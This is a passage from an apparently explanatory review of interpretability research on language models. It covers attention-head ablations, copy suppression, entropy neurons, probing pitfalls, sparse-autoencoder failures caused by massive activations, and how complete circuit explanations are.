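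The location of the heads may explain this difference. The score seems to come from the attention weights in layer 13, because the intact model's 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov gives for that layer. Ablating a head can change only later computations. The match with known regulation is strongest in late layers, so many of the "regulatory" heads may come too late to affect the score, whereas most of 20 random heads would come early enough. This would also explain why ablating all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. Ablating the "regulatory" heads did affect the model's own output, changing its logits 23 times as much as ablating random heads did.

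The comparison with random heads is therefore weak evidence that the "regulatory" heads are unimportant. Stronger evidence is that predictions did not improve when Kendiukhov added the attention weights to simple measurements, such as how much each gene's activity varies from cell to cell. That variation alone gives a score of 0.881, without any model. Attention can thus match known biology without improving predictions about it.

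### Choosing heads by where they attend

Even when attention patterns lead researchers to important heads, the result can depend heavily on which pattern they look for. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding heads that follow grammar. In "He sat on the chair", "chair" depends on "sat" (a relation linguists label *obl*), and "on" depends on "chair" (labelled *case*).

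The first rule ranks heads by how often their strongest attention links pairs such as "sat" and "chair". The second chains both relations and ranks heads by how often they link the two ends, "sat" and "on". Sashida and colleagues took the top 10% of heads (120) under each rule in GPT-2 XL. They flattened each head's attention by leaving the weight on the first token unchanged and spreading the rest evenly over the other tokens. This removes the head's selectivity among those tokens without disturbing any attention sink at the first token.

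They measured accuracy on BLiMP, where the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and on LAMBADA, where it has to predict a word from the broader context.

| Heads flattened | Drop on BLiMP | Drop on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for *obl* | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| Top 10% for *obl* + *case* | 4.81 points | 25.17 points |
| Both sets | 7.11 points | 32.99 points |

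All three sets did more damage than random sets of heads. But a researcher who used only the first rule would have missed most of the heads that matter for LAMBADA.

The second rule may have found these heads for reasons unrelated to grammar. In the text that Sashida and colleagues used for the rankings, about 48% of the *obl* + *case* pairs are neighbouring words, compared with 2% of the *obl* pairs. A head that always attends to the previous word would therefore do well under the second rule without following grammar, and such heads were among the few that mattered in the summarisation model. When they excluded neighbouring words, the best head's match was still higher for *obl* + *case* than for *obl* (56.6% against 40.7%), but they appear to have chosen the heads to flatten from the ranking that included neighbouring words.

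### Choosing heads by what they write

An attention pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore rank heads by what they write, with a method called LOCOS. They wanted to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer requires understanding a sentence rather than copying the words the question points to. For each head and each token $j$ in the text, they compute

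$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\,\mathbf{u}_y^\top W_O\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on the token, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the token's value vector, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $\mathbf{u}_y$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the correct answer's logit. Leaving aside normalisation and later layers, $\phi_j$ is the amount the head adds to that logit by reading token $j$.

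In the LOCOS paper's illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki". The first gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but does not raise the logit of "Yuki". The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit. LOCOS therefore ranks the second head higher, whereas a ranking by attention puts the first one higher.

A head's LOCOS score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the sentence that contains the answer, minus the head's average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere. The subtraction removes heads that promote the answer regardless of the text, for example because the answer is a common word.

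Gema and colleagues tested the rankings by mean-ablating the queries of the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B. They scored the model's answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Ranking used to choose 50 heads | Score after ablation |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same subtraction, applied to attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Older method, which looks for heads that copy the token they attend to | 0.292 |

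Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. About half of the improvement over the older method comes from comparing the relevant sentence with the rest of the text (third row of the table), and a ranking by attention can make that comparison too. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only ranking worked better than LOCOS. Ablating its top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 from LOCOS.

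Removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it, so the experiment could be circular. As a control, Gema and colleagues also ablated heads that add a lot to the answer's logit but mostly from outside the relevant sentence, and this did almost no harm. Ablating the LOCOS heads also left the model's arithmetic and its recall of facts from memory intact, so the evidence reaches the fourth of Huang's rungs, a specific causal contribution.

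It does so only for the heads as a group. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B were the same when the heads were ranked with a different causal test, which copies activations from one run into another. The method also doesn't show how each head turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki".

### A head that seemed to favour wrong answers

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0) puzzled researchers who studied the indirect-object task. In prompts where Mary hands something over and the model should name John as the recipient, the head lowers the score of "John". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out why by studying the head's behavior on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data.

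They found that the head mainly corrects a habit of repeating earlier words, in three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and".

1. Earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the text, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war".

Suppressing copied tokens improves predictions on ordinary text. In the indirect-object task, the copied name is the correct answer, so the same mechanism looks like a mistake.

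The head's weights support this account. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given word, and for 95.7% of words it was that same word.

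To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything that didn't fit the description. They kept what the head wrote after reading a token only if that token was among the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token the head was reading. They then compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The comparison point was mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the output:

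$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\%$$

If mean ablation moved the predictions by 0.0100 on average and the restricted head moved them by 0.0023, the description would account for 77% of the effect. The share of the effect it accounts for rises to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

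The other 23.1% remains unexplained. The 76.9% figure also leaves out the head's indirect effects through later layers, although these are smaller. The restricted head still used the attention weights that the real head computed, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers could predict those weights. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

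Researchers don't know why models develop heads that suppress copying. The 2023 preprint of *Copy Suppression* offers three theories. The heads may curb overconfidence, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They may undo crude copying by earlier layers. Or they may compensate for GPT-2's use of one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, which biases it toward repeating the current token. The third theory can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show a weaker form of copy suppression.

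McDougall and colleagues believed this to be the most comprehensive account of any component in a language model at the time, but head 10.7 is far from critical. Removing its direct effect raises the loss by only about 0.01, or perplexity by about 1%. (Copy suppression is also one source of self-repair.)

### One task compared with ordinary text

Head 10.7 became easier to understand once researchers looked beyond a single task. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for viewing attention heads on a broad range of text, and used it to re-examine heads that Anthropic researchers had previously explained on narrow tasks.

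An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 links the two tokens of a year. Researchers had previously identified it as a line-width head, which helps the model track how many characters it has written since the last line break. On broader text, the head also joins the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" back to "interpret". Its queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for line breaks, years and long words, so it probably does three unrelated jobs, only one of which the original explanation correctly described.

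Another head had seemed to select the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts it responded to most strongly contained such a question. It also helps the model label the sentiment of a text and keep track of who is speaking in a dialogue. In each case it seems to copy content that the model has already marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single, general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test on new text.

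The third case was the head that picks out a city that doesn't belong to a given country. On ordinary text, its attention often seemed to make no sense. In one passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head was again responding to a mismatch between places, but a reader could not tell this from the words alone.

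### Is any head critical and still unexplained?

Luger and colleagues studied the last two of these heads carefully but understand them only partly. They report no ablations, so we don't know whether either head is critical. Head 10.7 is also a poor test case, because its function is mostly known and its importance is slight.

Experiments that find large effects usually remove many heads at once, such as the 50 that LOCOS selects or the 120 in GPT-2 XL, and don't establish what each one does. Huang found five heads by ablating them one at a time, but did not work out what they compute. An important head with no known function may therefore be one that nobody has examined closely. To find a critical head that resists explanation, researchers would have to identify the heads whose individual ablation does the most damage, then study each as thoroughly as McDougall and colleagues studied head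 10.7.

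## Why do attention patterns and probes miss some functions?

Researchers usually start studying an unexplained head or neuron by plotting its attention pattern or training probes on its values. Both methods can find nothing even when the component has a definite function, and probes can also detect information that the model never uses.

### Values that never change

A probe learns which values go with which labels, so it needs values that differ. Mutual information measures how much knowing a value $X$ reduces the uncertainty about a label $Y$:

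$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once $X$ is known. If $X$ is the same on every input, knowing it does not reduce uncertainty about $Y$, so the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is zero. No probe on $X$ can then be more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In a linear probe, which computes $wx + b$, a constant $x$ only adds a fixed amount to $b$.

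If every text opens with the same marker, the first token's values at each layer are exactly the same for every text, because that token attends only to itself. Shi and colleagues found that even when texts open with different words, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input once massive activations have formed.

Massive activations are almost constant across inputs, but a probe can magnify the small differences and could in principle read something from them. Setting the activations to their means does no harm, so the model doesn't depend on these differences.

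Zero ablation can therefore show that a component is critical even when a probe finds no information in it, because the ablation removes the component's value while the probe relies on changes in that value. Optimal ablation is consistent with the probe, since it gives a component that never varies an importance of zero.

### Neurons that work through normalisation

Some neurons vary with the text in ways the model uses, but don't favour any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a group of these called entropy neurons. They are in the last layer and, in GPT-2 small, have unusually large output weights but a tiny direct effect on the logits.

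The matrix that produces the logits barely responds to some directions of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small it turns 768 channels into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen of the 768 perpendicular directions have almost no effect on any of them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. What they add still makes the stream longer, and the final normalisation divides everything by the stream's size:

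$$\text{logit}_t \approx \frac{\mathbf{u}_t^\top(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{n})}{\sigma(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n})} \approx \frac{\mathbf{u}_t^\top\mathbf{x}}{\sigma(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n})}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the rest of the stream, $\mathbf{n}$ is the neuron's contribution, $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, and $\sigma$ is the divisor. A larger $\mathbf{n}$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

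Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives the first a probability of 87%. If the neuron adds a perpendicular vector 1.73 times as long as $\mathbf{x}$, the stream doubles in length and the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0. The first token's probability falls to 67% and the third token's rises from 1.6% to 9.0%. The ranking is unchanged, so the model makes the same prediction with less confidence.

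Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by mean-ablating neurons both normally and with the final normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two ablations had about the same effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor made the effect much smaller, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of it. Mean ablation would have no effect if such neurons only contributed a constant bias, a role Katz and Belinkov had earlier speculated they play.

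Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for interpreting last-layer neurons, would miss this function because it treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. It multiplies a component's output by the output matrix to see which tokens the component promotes. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the resulting error for GPT-2 small's attention heads averaged 49% of the size of the true direct effect. A probe might do better with entropy neurons, but only if someone trained it on the model's uncertainty instead of on a topic or a part of speech.

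Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the variable divisor in each normalisation layer with a fixed number. In GPT-2 medium, mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons changed the loss before this conversion but had no effect afterwards. The converted model was also overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Fine-tuning explains part of the change in the neurons, because their effect also weakened in a control model that kept its normalisation. The disappearance of their effect may not be the only cause of the overconfidence.

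The neurons seem to lower the model's confidence, which reduces the loss from wrong predictions but slightly raises it on correct ones. When Stolfo and colleagues capped one of them, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small's last layer, at its average value, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose sharply where it gave a wrong token high probability. The neuron matters most in repeated text, where the model gives one next token a very high probability. Capping it during the second copy of a passage cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Its activation there depends on induction heads. Forcing three of them to attend only to the first token brought the activation close to its level before the repetition.

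A model's confidence also changes when developers train it to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after this training, and concluded that they can't explain the change. That conclusion may be premature, because the paper compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly they fire.

### What an attention weight leaves out

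An attention pattern gives the weight on each token but not the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(\mathbf{x}_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is that token's vector after the value and output matrices. They propose measuring the length of the whole product, $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(\mathbf{x}_j)\|$. If one token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.06. Another token with a weight of only 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than three times as much.

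In one head of BERT, the longest transformed vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. BERT's heads put much of their attention on the separator marker, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions, which had puzzled earlier researchers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker contributes little because its vectors are short where its weights are high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

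BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, a pattern that is nearly absent from the attention weights. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, meaning that rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues used each measure to match English words to their German counterparts. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with the length of the product of weight and vector.

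Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a short one can matter a lot if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The LOCOS ranking of retrieval heads accounts for direction, but only the direction that raises one particular answer's logit, so it would give a low score to a head that wrote in the same directions as entropy neurons.

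### Functions that are shared or rarely needed

Probing or ablating one component at a time can fail when a function depends on a combination. Suppose two neurons each independently take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a label is "yes" when they agree. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the label, because the label is "yes" half the time whatever that neuron's value is, but the two together determine the label. A linear probe would fail even with both neurons as input, because no weighted sum separates agreement from disagreement. Ablating a single head can also miss its function if backup heads take over when it is removed.

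Averaging over inputs hides rare functions. If ablating a component raises the loss by 3 on one input in a thousand and has no effect on the rest, the average rise is 0.003, less than a third of the already small effect of ablating GPT-2's copy-suppressing head. Probes have a similar problem. When a label applies to one input in a thousand, a probe that always answers "no" is 99.9% accurate, so overall accuracy barely indicates whether a probe has found the information.

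Entropy neurons may have a second function of this rarer kind. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tests models on prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, completed this prompt with "English", but with "Japanese" when 12 of its entropy neurons were mean-ablated.

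Such switches were uncommon. Ablating the entropy neurons made Phi-1.5 copy the context in 0.4% of the prompts it had originally answered from memory, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. The change was clearest among prompts where it had given neither answer, with 2.5% switching to copying, compared with 0.3% for random sets. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall effect differed less from that of random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying. The results support a slight influence of that kind, but they are weaker evidence that these neurons determine whether a model answers from memory or context.

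### Information that the model doesn't use

Probes can also suggest a function where there is none. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in its last layer. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's vectors, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words.

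Probes on BERT recognised the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%, compared with about 59% for guessing. Yet removing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% in one case and 94.3% in the other. Accuracy was this high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property harmed word prediction, though six properties are too few to establish whether the two are related.

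The result for phrase boundaries holds only for that setting. With the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.4. Earlier layers may also use phrase boundaries before the information reaches the last layer.

For other properties, the removal method took out too much. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 channels. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the method with mean projection, which removes only one direction per class. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal. Each control removes the same number of directions as the method beside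 it, but chosen at random.

| Property removed | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so the large drops aren't evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection passed this control in all three cases, and LEACE, another targeted method, gave similar results. BERT seems to use these properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't retest phrase boundaries. The original method is unlikely to have missed any harm there because it removes too much, although it removes only what a linear classifier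 can find.

Mean projection relies on the average vector of each class, which a few extreme values can shift a long way. In a model with massive activations, researchers would probably have to exclude the tokens where they occur.

### Sparse autoencoders and the first token

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope each direction, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

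Massive activations disrupt this training because it penalises squared error. In the LLaMA2-7B example, a spike token's vector has a squared length of about 8.5 million, compared with about 164 for an ordinary token. A 1% error in the spike token's vector therefore gives a squared error of about 850, roughly five times the error from not reconstructing an ordinary token at all.

One solution is to leave such tokens out. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, but excluded the markers that open and close a text from both training and evaluation. The autoencoders therefore could not learn features for the opening marker, where a Gemma 2 model's massive activations can occur, and this gap doesn't affect their published scores.

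Not everyone excludes the first position. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what happens when it stays in. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction because of massive activations. A dictionary can represent this direction with one feature, or with several that lean to different sides. For example, two features at an angle $\theta$ on either side of it add up to

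$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) + (\cos\theta, -\sin\theta) = (2\cos\theta, 0)$$

The sideways parts cancel for any $\theta$, so there are endless equally good solutions, and each training run arrives at a different one.

This produces features that look critical but have no meaning. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much zeroing each one harmed the model. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features drawn at random. Most of the harm came from breaking the cancellation. In four models, removing only a feature's sideways part caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. An unexplained critical feature may therefore be a product of the autoencoder rather than part of the model.

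Excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose large values also occur at other positions. A more general remedy is to remove the direction before training and add it back afterwards. This raised the share of top features that recurred in another run to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

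Outlier dimensions cause a different failure, in which some features of a sparse autoencoder don't activate. A large average value in some channels pushes each feature's input up or down, depending on the feature's direction. Features that point away from the average can start training with inputs that are always negative, which leaves them dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) divides the length of the average vector by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio predicted well how many features were dead at the start (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two kinds of dead feature). Training can revive them once the autoencoder has learned the average, but this is very slow when the ratio is high.

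### Putting the tests together

Because each method has its own failures, some researchers want to require several kinds of evidence at once. In June 2026, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, proposed four tests for the claim that an attention head carries a particular computation:

1. Zero-ablating the head harms one kind of task more than others.
2. A probe can read the task from the head's output.
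3. Putting the original output back repairs the damage.
4. Copying the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation changes the answer accordingly.

A head in the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three tests for sums with clock times. Restoring its output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying it from another subtraction prompt raised that log-probability even more, by 1.338, so the copied output carried something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

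None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests. But the full fourth test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it may not be sensitive enough. To check the test's sensitivity, Quirke inserted a vector already known to encode a task. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The heads were tested with this second kind of prompt.

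These tests suit components that carry a specific instruction, but many critical components don't carry one. Massive activations would fail the first two tests because they are neither specific to one task nor decodable. Entropy neurons would fail the fourth even if the copying worked perfectly, because Quirke requires a change in the top-ranked answer and these neurons don't change the ranking.

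## How much of a model do interpretability methods leave unexplained?

An explanation can be correct about every component it covers and still omit others that the model relies on. Researchers measure what is missing in several ways, and the results can differ widely. For one model, a set of features accounts for 99.96% of the variance in a layer's activations by the usual measure, but only 67% by a stricter one.

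### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced three widely used criteria for judging a circuit. They worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task, and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. To test it, they mean-ablated all the other heads, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This preserved the grammatical information but removed the information identifying the answer. They measured $F(C)$, the average margin by which the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's when only the circuit $C$ was working. In the full model $M$, the margin was 3.56.

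A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the full model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. Here the difference was 0.46, which means the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's margin. (The figure of 76.9% for GPT-2's copy-suppressing head also measures faithfulness, but for a description of a single head.)

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate paths, A and B, and either one alone gives the right answer. If a researcher finds A, misses B, and publishes a circuit that lists only A, that circuit still counts as faithful because it gives the right answer.

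| Ablated | Published circuit | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Path A | 0 | 1 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, because it matches the model as long as nothing in it is missing. The omission shows up only after ablating A, when the circuit fails and the model carries on using B. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete only if it keeps matching the model whichever of its components one removes. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

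$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those components, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. In the example, choosing A as $K$ gives a score of 1, the worst possible.

Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For each component $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

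is large. The set $K$ is there to deal with redundancy. In a circuit that lists both paths, removing one part of A makes no difference while B is intact, but it destroys the answer once B is gone.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check completeness exhaustively. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, and the scores were small. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the score most, and reached scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal margin. These scores showed that the circuit was missing something, but the heads in the subsets came from several groups and had no obvious connection, so the search did not reveal what was missing.

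The simpler of two circuits was more faithful, differing from the model by only 0.1, even though it left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. This may be because the omitted heads push the margin in opposite directions. Testing random subsets of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

The 87% figure also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every feed-forward block running and didn't try to explain what these blocks contribute, although the model couldn't do the task when they removed all the blocks after the first layer.

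Even so, the incomplete circuit led to a correct prediction about new inputs. According to the circuit, the model finds the answer by ruling out whichever name occurs twice, so it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%.

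### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Much recent work explains activations in terms of features from sparse autoencoders instead of heads. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is the difference between an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and the approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that it builds from a few features. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}\|^2}$$

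Here $\mathbf{m}$ stands for the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average gives 1.

Karl Li's *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) found that public autoencoders for small Pythia models left 6% to 22% of the variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan excluded the single direction that massive activations dominate. Their standard autoencoders, which use 64 features at a time, left 12% to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

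The error that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing a model's activations is partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict this error from the original activation. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Predicting only the error's squared length worked better, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. Autoencoders seem to systematically fail to learn some parts of the activation.

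By contrast, the part of the error that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, provided they used the same number of features at a time. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part doesn't consist of features that a bigger autoencoder would eventually learn. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the unpredictable part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The difference is modest and comes from the errors of just one autoencoder.

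They also excluded the first 200 tokens of every text, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. Their results therefore don't cover the first token, where massive activations most often occur.

A more direct test of a reconstruction is to substitute it for the original activation, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the loss rises. Delisle and Tan call this increase the splice cost. When Engels and colleagues restored one part of the error at a time, each part, including the unpredictable one, reduced the increase roughly in proportion to its size.

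Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them increases the model's loss, partly because of how autoencoders handle massive activations. Delisle and Tan excluded the dominant direction from the autoencoder's training, which reduced this increase by up to 44% with the same number of active features.

### Why 95% of the variance isn't 95% of the behaviour

Variance depends on squared distances, so a few huge values can outweigh everything else. Let $w$ be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction. The total is then a weighted average:

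$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the dominant direction holds 90% of the variance. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance leaves 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% unexplained. Its score would be 95% of variance explained, even though it missed half of the variance outside that direction.

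In real models, the usual score, the share of total variance explained, can greatly understate an autoencoder's error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the score understated this error about 890-fold. Much of the score reflects how well the autoencoders distinguish tokens that carry massive activations from tokens that don't. The distortion is milder in Google's Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, where the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported error. Some other public autoencoders normalise activations first, which also reduces the distortion.

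Even with the dominant direction left out, a reconstruction can explain most of an activation's variance and little of the model's behaviour, because the model doesn't use every direction equally. For example, an activation might have two independent parts, one with 95% of the variance and one with 5%, and later layers might use only the smaller part. A reconstruction that kept only the larger part would then explain 95% of the variance and none of the behaviour.

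### Tracing a circuit through a whole model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders to replace all of a model's feed-forward blocks with features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%.

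When the transcoder replaced the small model's feed-forward blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study one prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed corrections and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

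They draw the result as an attribution graph, which shows how input tokens and active features contribute to one another and to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs in the graph, so the graph doesn't explain what produces them.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. It was 0.80 for a 10-million-feature transcoder. The replacement score, which counts only influence traceable all the way back to the input tokens, was 0.61. It is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. Paths in an example graph from a transcoder of this size averaged 2.3 steps. If each step accounts for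 80% of the influence, 2.3 steps account for about 0.8^2.3, or 60%.

This completeness score differs from the incompleteness score of Wang and colleagues. It describes the influences in a single run and doesn't test what happens when parts of the circuit are missing, so it could be high even if the model had an unused backup path.

The graphs people read are smaller. Ameisen and colleagues usually remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which lowers completeness by around 20%. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, and a version with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

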